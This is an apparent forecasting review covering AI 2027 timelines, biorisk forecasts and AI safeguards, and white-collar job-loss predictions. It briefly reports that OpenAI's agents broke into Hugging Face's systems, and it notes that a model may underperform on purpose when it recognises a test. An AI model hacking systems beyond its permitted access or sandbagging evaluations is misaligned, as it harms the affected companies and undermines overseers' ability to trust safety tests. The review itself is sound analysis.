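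On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how METR's researchers studied internal data, interviewed staff and combined many test results into one index of model performance. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about test difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

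Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's share of the extra speed would be 80% of 0.9, or about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast as before. That would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

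They checked the new date in several ways. Extending recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on Anthropic's internal data or on METR's reading of it. Selecting runs from the old model is especially doubtful, because a model that assigned the present such a low probability may also be wrong about what comes next. The authors called their investigation of what had gone wrong "highly preliminary" and said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent.

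The evidence also comes from one company. METR concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but it left the evidence for this out of the public version of its report. A government that took the forecast seriously could start by asking to see that evidence. This would take very little effort and could show whether more drastic measures made sense.

### Readers in Washington

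Vice President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause. The interview shows that the scenario had reached someone with the power to act on it, but that he had drawn no clear policy from it.

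The scenario's influence on Congress is harder to establish. In June 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing on AI and competition with China (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Jack Clark of Anthropic said extremely powerful AI might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. Representative Ritchie Torres compared the race for superintelligence to the race for the atomic bomb and said the winner would probably set the rules for the rest of the world. Both remarks could have come from the scenario, but Anthropic had its own forecasts and politicians had been talking about an AI race for years.

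Kokotajlo spoke to Congress himself on 30 September 2026, at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI". The immediate reason for the hearing was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In his opening remarks, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo didn't mention *AI 2027*, but he described the same process, in which AI systems build their successors faster than people can follow. He gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028.

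He asked Congress to force AI companies to be more open, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and allowed it six days on the premises. He also asked for the government to make companies spend less of their computing power on AI research, for example 10% instead of about half. More openness would be useful whether automated research is two years away or ten. The case for limiting computing power depends far more on the forecast, because the limit would be much more expensive and is hard to justify unless automation is both near and dangerous.

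*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. The chairman, Josh Hawley, argued for making developers pay for damage their systems cause. The case for this liability rests on a break-in that had already happened and doesn't require a forecast of superintelligence.

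### The critics

When Kokotajlo acknowledged in late 2025 that his forecast dates had moved later, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained publicly. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus describes Krishnan as angry at having been misled. The complaint was only partly fair, because the authors' median forecasts were later than 2027. But when Kokotajlo pointed this out to a commenter on the project's blog, the commenter replied that 2027 had become the authors' "claim to fame".

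Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He accepted that events could unfold as it described but thought this very unlikely. He also argued that stories of imminent AGI work as marketing for companies like OpenAI, and that Washington had built its AI policy around a fantasy because officials listened to podcasts that excluded sceptics. Marcus offers little evidence of how the scenario affected policy, though Vance's remark shows that at least one senior official had read it.

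Marcus is right, and Kokotajlo agrees, that a detailed story is unlikely to come true in full. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. But the same calculation would count against an equally detailed story in which AI progress stalls. Showing that one version is improbable doesn't give policymakers the figure they need, which is the combined probability of all the futures in which AI automates its own development, including those where it happens in another year or at another company.

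Collier objected more broadly that a forecast deserves more scepticism the further it departs from historical precedent. Kokotajlo thinks people often misjudge what counts as a departure. He argues that economists who say output can't grow by more than 10% a year would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution by the same reasoning, and that some plants and animals multiply within weeks. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, someone predicting that no industrial revolution was coming would have been right. Both points are sound. History supports starting with a low probability of such a change, and the question is whether measurements like METR's are strong enough evidence to raise it.

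The scenario may also encourage the race it warns about. A reader who believes that superintelligence is two years away and that China is a few months behind could easily conclude that America should go faster, as Vance's answer to Douthat shows. The forecast would then be partly self-fulfilling. Its authors say that they wrote a prediction, not a recommendation, and in their story the race gets everyone killed. In July 2026 they recommended a different course in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project calls "the least bad plan" it knows of. By November they wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

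These replies show that the authors don't want a race, but readers can accept a forecast without accepting its advice. It is also unclear how Chinese readers interpreted the story. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that one mainstream outlet left out the race between China and the United States, though it cautions against generalizing from a single case.

### Testing policies against a scenario

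The AI Futures Project has also proposed a use for scenarios that doesn't require them to come true. In what it calls "scenario scrutiny", it challenges people who propose AI policies to write out, step by step, what would happen if governments adopted them in a detailed scenario. The aim is to find where the plan fails. One warning sign is that the plan works only if a major participant acts against its own interests.

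A hypothetical case based on the scenario's premises can illustrate Kokotajlo's proposed limit on research computing. In January 2027, OpenBrain is about to automate coding, and DeepCent is six months behind. Congress then passes a law that cuts the share of computing power OpenBrain may use for AI research from 50% to 10%, which is assumed to halve the speed of its research.

The first problem appears within weeks, because OpenBrain has an incentive to describe experiments as services for customers. The law therefore needs a precise definition of research and inspectors who can check what the chips are doing. By July, OpenBrain has made only three months of progress while DeepCent has made six, so OpenBrain's lead has shrunk to three months. At this rate it will be gone by January 2028. Advisers now tell the president that China is about to overtake the United States, which is a strong reason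 to lift the limit just as the technology is becoming most dangerous.

The limit could still be a good idea, but its supporters need a plan for the summer of 2027. They could negotiate a matching, verifiable limit in China, or present the American limit as a six-month measure and say in advance what safety work has to happen in that time. The result also depends heavily on DeepCent's position. If it started two years behind, it would need four years to catch up, and the president would be under much less pressure. Anyone proposing the limit should therefore find out how far behind Chinese companies are.

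One reader of the proposal objected that leaders such as Trump don't reliably follow their country's interests, so checking a plan against those interests is misleading. The authors answered that they use this as a sanity check. They count it against a plan if it needs a president to behave irrationally, but its supporters can still argue that the president probably will. Another reader pointed out that scenarios often assume somebody has the legal power to order and enforce a pause, and said writers should have to state that assumption explicitly.

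A bigger difficulty is that this kind of test depends on guessing how governments will react, where Kokotajlo's record is weakest. According to Nardo, the AI Futures Project's own models take political responses as given rather than predicting them. A tester can partly address this by running the same policy through several futures, including one in which China's laboratories stay separate, as they have so far. If the limit on computing power fails only when DeepCent is close behind, the limit's supporters know which assumption to check before asking Congress to vote for it.

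## Forecasts of biological risk and the safeguards tied to them

AI companies restrict their chatbots to prevent someone from using them to make a virus and start an epidemic. This has never happened, so the companies and their critics rely on tests of what the models know, a few experiments with people, and forecasts. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the research, found much of it speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Since then, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk numerically, and have run a trial that could prove some of those estimates wrong.

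### What the experts predicted

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

The researchers then described thirteen things that large language models might be able to do by early 2026, and asked how each would change the risk. One was matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failed experiments. The median expert estimated that the risk would be 1.5% if AI managed this, five times the baseline. The generalists gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and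 the efficacy of safeguards*.

In a related scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if governments and companies adopted two safeguards. The first was to keep the most advanced models private and make it hard for users to trick them into giving dangerous help. The second was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

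Because these forecasts are conditional, the forecasters may have raised the risk to 1.5% partly because they expected AI to improve at other things too, and lowered it to 0.4% partly because they expected governments that adopt the safeguards to be better at catching terrorists.

### From a probability to expected deaths

Multiplying the annual probability of an epidemic by the number of people it would kill gives the expected deaths per year. The survey's figure of 100,000 deaths is a minimum. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

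| Situation | Yearly risk | Expected deaths at 100,000 per epidemic | Expected deaths at 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 7,500 |
| AI matches the top virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 | 37,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts | 1.25% | 1,250 | 31,250 |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 10,000 |

If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the two safeguards together would save an expected 850 to 21,250 lives a year. If there is a 10% chance of that happening, and the safeguards save no lives otherwise, the expected number falls to 85 to 2,125.

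Ranking the two safeguards also requires knowing the effect and cost of each one alone. Suppose that restrictions on AI models alone would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.75% and cost $50 million a year, while DNA screening alone would cut it to 0.7% and cost $100 million a year. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the restrictions would save 500 expected lives at $100,000 each, and screening would save 550 at about $182,000 each. A government with limited money should therefore start with the restrictions. Adding screening would then cut the risk from 0.75% to 0.4%, saving another 350 expected lives at about $286,000 each.

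The number of deaths per epidemic does not change that order, because it multiplies both sides. The order would also stay the same if every risk in the calculation were ten times too high. However, the size of the risk matters a great deal when a government compares either safeguard with something else it could buy, such as vaccines for an ordinary disease.

Forecasting also matters when a company has promised to act above a certain level of harm. Righetti starts with the number of people who have a given level of training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many could carry out an attack without being stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack, he estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic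 from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion, which he says meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm".

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was a rise from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. At the same value per death, the extra 6,000 come to about $50 billion, half of OpenAI's line. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Righetti's 14,000 is the median of many simulated results, whereas multiplying his central estimates (1.05% and 2.5 million) gives about 26,000. An expected-harm calculation ought to use the mean, which is higher than the median because a few simulations have enormous death tolls. So a company could honestly report this scenario as either above or below the line. Righetti's 90% range for the deaths runs from 1,200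 to 305,000.

### A test that AI had already passed

Most of the people Williams and colleagues surveyed thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The experts had expected this result to add so much risk that the researchers had teams of virologists take the test. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, matched the best team. AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen capabilities, which involved long written answers about biological threats.

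Forecasting panels have made the same mistake about mathematics and programming, but here it was partly excusable because nobody had yet measured how well a team of virologists would do. The forecasters had to guess both the human score and the AI's.

Taken literally, the survey implied that the risk was now close to 1.5%, since the condition had been met. Forecasters don't seem to have drawn that conclusion. In another survey later in 2025, 77 people answered a nearly identical question, and their median estimate was still 0.3%. They may not have known that the condition had been met. Or the first group may have pictured a system that could beat virologists as an AI of the 2030s, and o3 was much less capable than that. A test score is a poor condition for a forecast if people expect it to come with many other abilities and it doesn't.

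### The trial with novices

The second survey accompanied an experiment. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' biological safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that represented some of the skills needed to make a virus.

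*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 people (5.2%) in the chatbot group completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the group without a chatbot. Before anyone knew these results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table divides the figure with AI by the figure without.

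| Who predicted | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, although the groups were small and Parry and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences. The virologists erred mainly by overestimating how well novices would do without AI, predicting that nearly a third would succeed. They expected AI to raise that rate by only a third, the smallest proportional increase that any group predicted.

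That may have been about right. Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so chance strongly affected the headline result. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Together, these results most likely mean that AI helped a little.

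The trial can't entirely rule out a dangerous effect. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the core tasks extends to a 2.62-fold increase in the success rate, which would raise it from 6.6% to about 17%. That increase of 11 percentage points is slightly larger than the 10 points in Righetti's scenario, but it would be less alarming because the trial's tasks were easier than a complete project.

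One of the study's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, and those companies would welcome a finding of little effect. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant belonged to.

### How far the risk estimates moved

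Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, 0.005% works out to 5 expected deaths a year and 1% to 1,000.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the fifteen people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Estimates also moved closer together, though this may be partly because people had seen each other's forecasts.

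A small revision seems right, because the question included accidental releases from laboratories, and helping novices with a chatbot hardly affects those. Respondents did treat the trial as relevant. Their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with AI.

The forecasters did not expect anything like that soon. Their median forecast for the chatbot group was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the study and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people instead of four. Many of the same kinds of people had recently predicted that a virology test result would come at least five years later than it did, so their forecast of slow progress could easily be wrong too.

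### Too low on test scores, too high on practical effect

Forecasters underestimated what AI would know about virology and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a project requires a correct plan, which a beginner has a 50% chance of producing, and skilled practical work, which the beginner has a 2% chance of getting right. The chance of success is 1%. An AI that always supplies a correct plan would score well on tests of planning but raise the chance of success only to 2%. If a later AI also raises the chance of getting the practical work right to 20%, the chance of success rises to 20%.

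How the participants worked offers some evidence for this explanation. Beginners often couldn't tell when a chatbot was wrong, and 40% of the chatbot group never showed it a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, likewise find that AI's help with information is close to its limit, while its measured help with a whole project is low and uneven. They regard this reassurance as temporary because they expect laboratory automation and specialised software to weaken the practical barriers.

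The evidence that AI's knowledge has outrun forecasts is stronger than the evidence about its practical effect. Many tests show the gain in knowledge, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most public multiple-choice tests in this area are now close to useless because AI scores so highly on them. The claim about practical effect comes mainly from one trial with nine successes. The forecasting errors also point in opposite directions, so they can cancel out in an overall estimate of risk. This may explain why an estimate stays near 0.3%.

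### Objections and later evidence

One objection to testing novices is that AI will probably help trained people first, because they ask better questions and notice bad answers. A trial of novices would therefore reveal the danger late. Anterola and colleagues also complain that too many evaluations focus on novices.

The case for testing novices anyway is that there are so many of them. Righetti's model includes about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 20 million science graduates. In his dangerous scenario, AI enables about 30,000 more of the specialists and 2 million more of the graduates to make a virus. He assumes that a specialist is about five times as likely as a graduate to try, but the graduates still account for most of the added risk. Trials with novices would therefore give a better measure of how large the danger had become, though trials with specialists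 would give earlier warning.

The models in the trial are also old, and four new ones came out while it was still running, according to a post for METR by one of its authors. Anthropic has since run its own trials, in which people wrote laboratory plans with and without AI. Anterola and colleagues report that scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as without AI, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, released that November. Anthropic had set a doubling as its warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, helped slightly less. These trials were small and reported without margins of error, so the rise and the fall could both be noise. A model may also do worse on purpose if it recognises a test. On the virology test, the best score had reached about 52% by April 2026, against 22% for human experts.

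There is now also some evidence about whether people would try to misuse AI in biology, which forecasters had to guess. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers biological misuse among the activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, the American radio station WDBO reported, somebody asked Claude for help with making a virus more harmful. These cases show that a few people do try, but not that they would have succeeded with AI's help.

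### How companies turn judgments into thresholds

The leading AI companies have each published a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model has them. For biology, the lower thresholds are similar. Anthropic's covers significant help to people "with basic technical backgrounds" who want chemical or biological weapons, and OpenAI's, called "High", covers meaningful help to "novice" actors. Google DeepMind's covers extra expected harm "at severe scale" from people with low to medium resources. Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for help that would let an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

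| Date | Model | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Treated as over the lower threshold, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Treated as "High", as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below Google DeepMind's threshold |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Still treated as "High" |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Over the lower threshold, below the higher one |
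| September 2026 | A later Claude Mythos model | Over the lower threshold, below the higher one |

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both put the burden of proof on showing that their models were safe, although neither said that its model was definitely dangerous. Anthropic released Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 was. The evidence from human trials was limited. Anthropic's trials used groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found no such trials from the six other companies it checked.

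In hindsight, the Active Site trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help, so the safeguards came early. Adopting them then was still defensible because reliable filters take months to build, and the METR post argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

The higher threshold has been harder to apply. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 statement that, read literally, the threshold describes significant help that "many models already" give. Anthropic added that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. Its framework now calls for a "compelling argument" that the risk hasn't risen significantly, rather than specifying in advance which test results would count. This leaves so much discretion that two careful people could reach opposite decisions about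 the same model. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines the September 2026 decision, objects that some of the key evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace this discretion with a numerical threshold. They calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks per year, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm per success. They could start from real incidents for cyberattacks, but they had no data to check any of the three figures for biological attacks, and decided that no numerical threshold was yet defensible there. They describe a possible threshold based on expert estimates of how much AI helps with each stage of an attack. It would count only help with the practical stages, where most attempts would fail. No one has yet published the necessary estimates.

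### Safeguards that were not running

The forecast that safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% assumes that the safeguards work. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not been running on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The lapse covered 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are not the people most likely to attempt a biological attack, but the company was wrong about its own safeguards for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, notes that Anthropic's rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened as a result, though not beyond "low".

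The survey also left out the safeguards' downsides. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that dangerous and useful research can look the same. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom, and a filter that blocks questions about toxins would hinder such work. A ranking of safeguards by expected deaths should include deaths caused by delays to new medicines.

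### Do the laboratories use the forecasts?

There is no clear evidence that any AI company has used these forecasts to set a threshold or to decide that a model has crossed one. The companies justify these decisions mainly with their own tests. The summary of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* cites no forecasts and rates risks in words, as "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new ones.

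It is hard to say whether the surveyed experts would agree. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, a yearly risk of 0.3% means 7,500 expected deaths a year, even though the percentage sounds very low. If Anthropic gave a range of probabilities for each phrase, outsiders could compare its view with the forecasts and ask what evidence would change a model's rating.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts translate test scores into probabilities, an approach the nuclear industry also uses. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested using skilled forecasters as a partial substitute for scarce specialists, but nobody has worked out how to check such estimates against reality. Public forecasting sites offer little help so far. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) gave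 October 2027 as the date for the higher of Anthropic's danger levels, but that estimate came from three people.

A company needs a good forecast more when it can't tighten a model's safeguards after release. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if the results are bad. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so money is not the main obstacle. But the plan works only for models that a company keeps on its own computers. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't add filters to the copies, even if a trial finds a serious danger six months later.

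## Forecasts of white-collar job losses since 2025

Companies have a reason to replace office workers with AI as soon as it does the work more cheaply. In an interview published on 28 May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Frey and Osborne had set no firm date for their 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

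### What Amodei predicted

Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. He hoped to push both to prepare, and thought workers would be slightly better off if the warning got through. He would presumably be glad if those preparations kept his forecast from coming true. The remedies he and others discussed with Axios included briefings for Congress, retraining, and a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from the use of their models.

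The five years in Amodei's warning end on 28 May 2030. The unemployment part will be easy to check because the government publishes a rate every month. But there is no official count of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Amodei didn't define them. He also said only that this "could" happen, so unemployment of 4% in 2030 wouldn't strictly prove him wrong.

About 270 million Americans are aged 16 or over, and 62% of them have a job or are looking for one. At an unemployment rate of 4.2%, about 7 million people are out of work. At 10%, the number would be nearly 17 million, and at 20%, more than 33 million.

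*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts how Amodei's emphasis has also changed since May 2025. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the other 10% and produce about ten times as much. In June he was again warning of lasting job losses, and asked for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Anyone grading his forecasts in 2030 should use his May 2025 statement, because someone who makes several incompatible forecasts is likely to get one right.

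### What economists expected

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public detailed questions about AI and the American economy. They published the results in March 2026 in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for this changed little.

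Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can outdo every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerical worker. The scenarios covered only what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

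They then made unconditional forecasts, which reflected their overall view of the future, and conditional ones for each scenario. The table gives the economists' median forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 or over who work or are looking for work.

| Forecast | If AI progress is slow | If it is rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, five years to 2030 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
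| Participation in 2030 | 61.5% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Participation in 2050 | 59.2% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Unemployment in 2050 | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Even 20 years after the rapid scenario arrives, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year, below the average for the post-war boom. They expected firms to adopt AI slowly, as they had adopted electricity and personal computers, and they expected an ageing population and shortages of power and chips to limit growth. People from AI companies and policy institutes expected larger effects in that scenario, with growth of 5.3% and unemployment of 8% by 2050. Karger and colleagues concede that some respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

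The economists' forecast of 6% unemployment after rapid AI progress can't be compared directly with Amodei's 10% to 20%, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and they account for most of the effect the economists expected. If 59.3% of adults are in the labour force and 6% of those are unemployed, 55.7% of adults have jobs. If participation stayed at 62% and unemployment rose to 10%, 55.8% of adults would have jobs. The economists' rapid scenario therefore leaves about as many people without work as the low end of Amodei's range. This comparison is rough because it multiplies medians from separate questions, and part of the fall in employment comes from ageing, since even the slow scenario leaves only 58.4% of adults in work. Still, the two sides seem to disagree less about what very capable AI would do to employment than the headline figures suggest,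 though they disagree a great deal about how likely such AI is by 2030.

Karger and colleagues estimated AI's effect on labor force participation in 2050 by comparing forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. Participation is 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid progress, a difference of about 11 million people, which they rounded to 10 million. They warn that, as with other conditional forecasts, AI may not cause the whole difference. The economists' pooled forecasts for rapid progress also span a very wide range, with about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45%, which has no precedent in modern American statistics.

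### What the economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mostly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose two economists, Anna and Ben, forecast the share of jobs that AI will eliminate. Anna gives rapid progress a 40% chance and Ben gives it 60%. Both expect no losses if progress is slow. If it is rapid, Anna expects AI to eliminate 3% of jobs and Ben expects 8%. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 2 points in both scenarios. The average forecast of job losses under rapid progress is 6% rather than 5.5%, because Ben thinks rapid progress is more likely and so gets more weight in that scenario. The total variance of 16 has four sources.

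| Source of variance | Calculation | Share in the example | Share in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the effects | 2² = 4 | 25% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about the effects | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (8 − 3)² = 3 | 19% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about AI progress | 0.4 × 0.6 × 6² = 8.64 | 54% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.1² × 6² = 0.36 | 2% | 0.3% |

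Anna and Ben's disagreement about the effects matters about eight times as much as their disagreement about AI progress. Among the real economists the ratio was more than fifty, and it was higher still for participation in 2050 (39.7% against 0.2%). So Cunningham's explanation doesn't fit these economists. The standing expert panel's answers also count against it. In February 2026 its members thought rapid progress more likely than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were hardly different.

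I would put more weight on the first row of the table than Karger and colleagues do in their headline. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario, so it is more accurate to say that economists are unsure than that they disagree.

The result also depends on who answers the survey. If Anna had given rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben 90%, disagreement about AI progress would contribute 9 to the variance and disagreement about the effects only about 1. A survey with more people who think like Amodei could therefore have supported Cunningham. Two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may also have different AI capabilities in mind, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because most respondents who departed from the scenarios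 did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

### The labour market by the end of 2026

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The rate would have to more than double in the three and a half years before Amodei's deadline to reach the range he forecast.

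Counts of layoffs attributed to AI are small but unreliable. Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported by the Miami Herald. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people American employers lay off every month.

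Workers give a much higher number. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 of them in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, while 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of the roughly 160 million employed Americans is almost 5 million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. But workers often can't know why they lost a job, and a few careless answers can greatly change so small a percentage. Companies may also misstate the cause, either by calling a cut due to AI "restructuring" or by blaming AI for a cut they would have made anyway, because it sounds modern.

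Neither count includes jobs that companies never filled. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause. The estimate is the most worrying of the overall figures, and it fits the part of Amodei's warning that no official statistic covers. But the decline began when ChatGPT was five months old and could do very little office work unaided. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the pre-pandemic trend would otherwise have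 continued.

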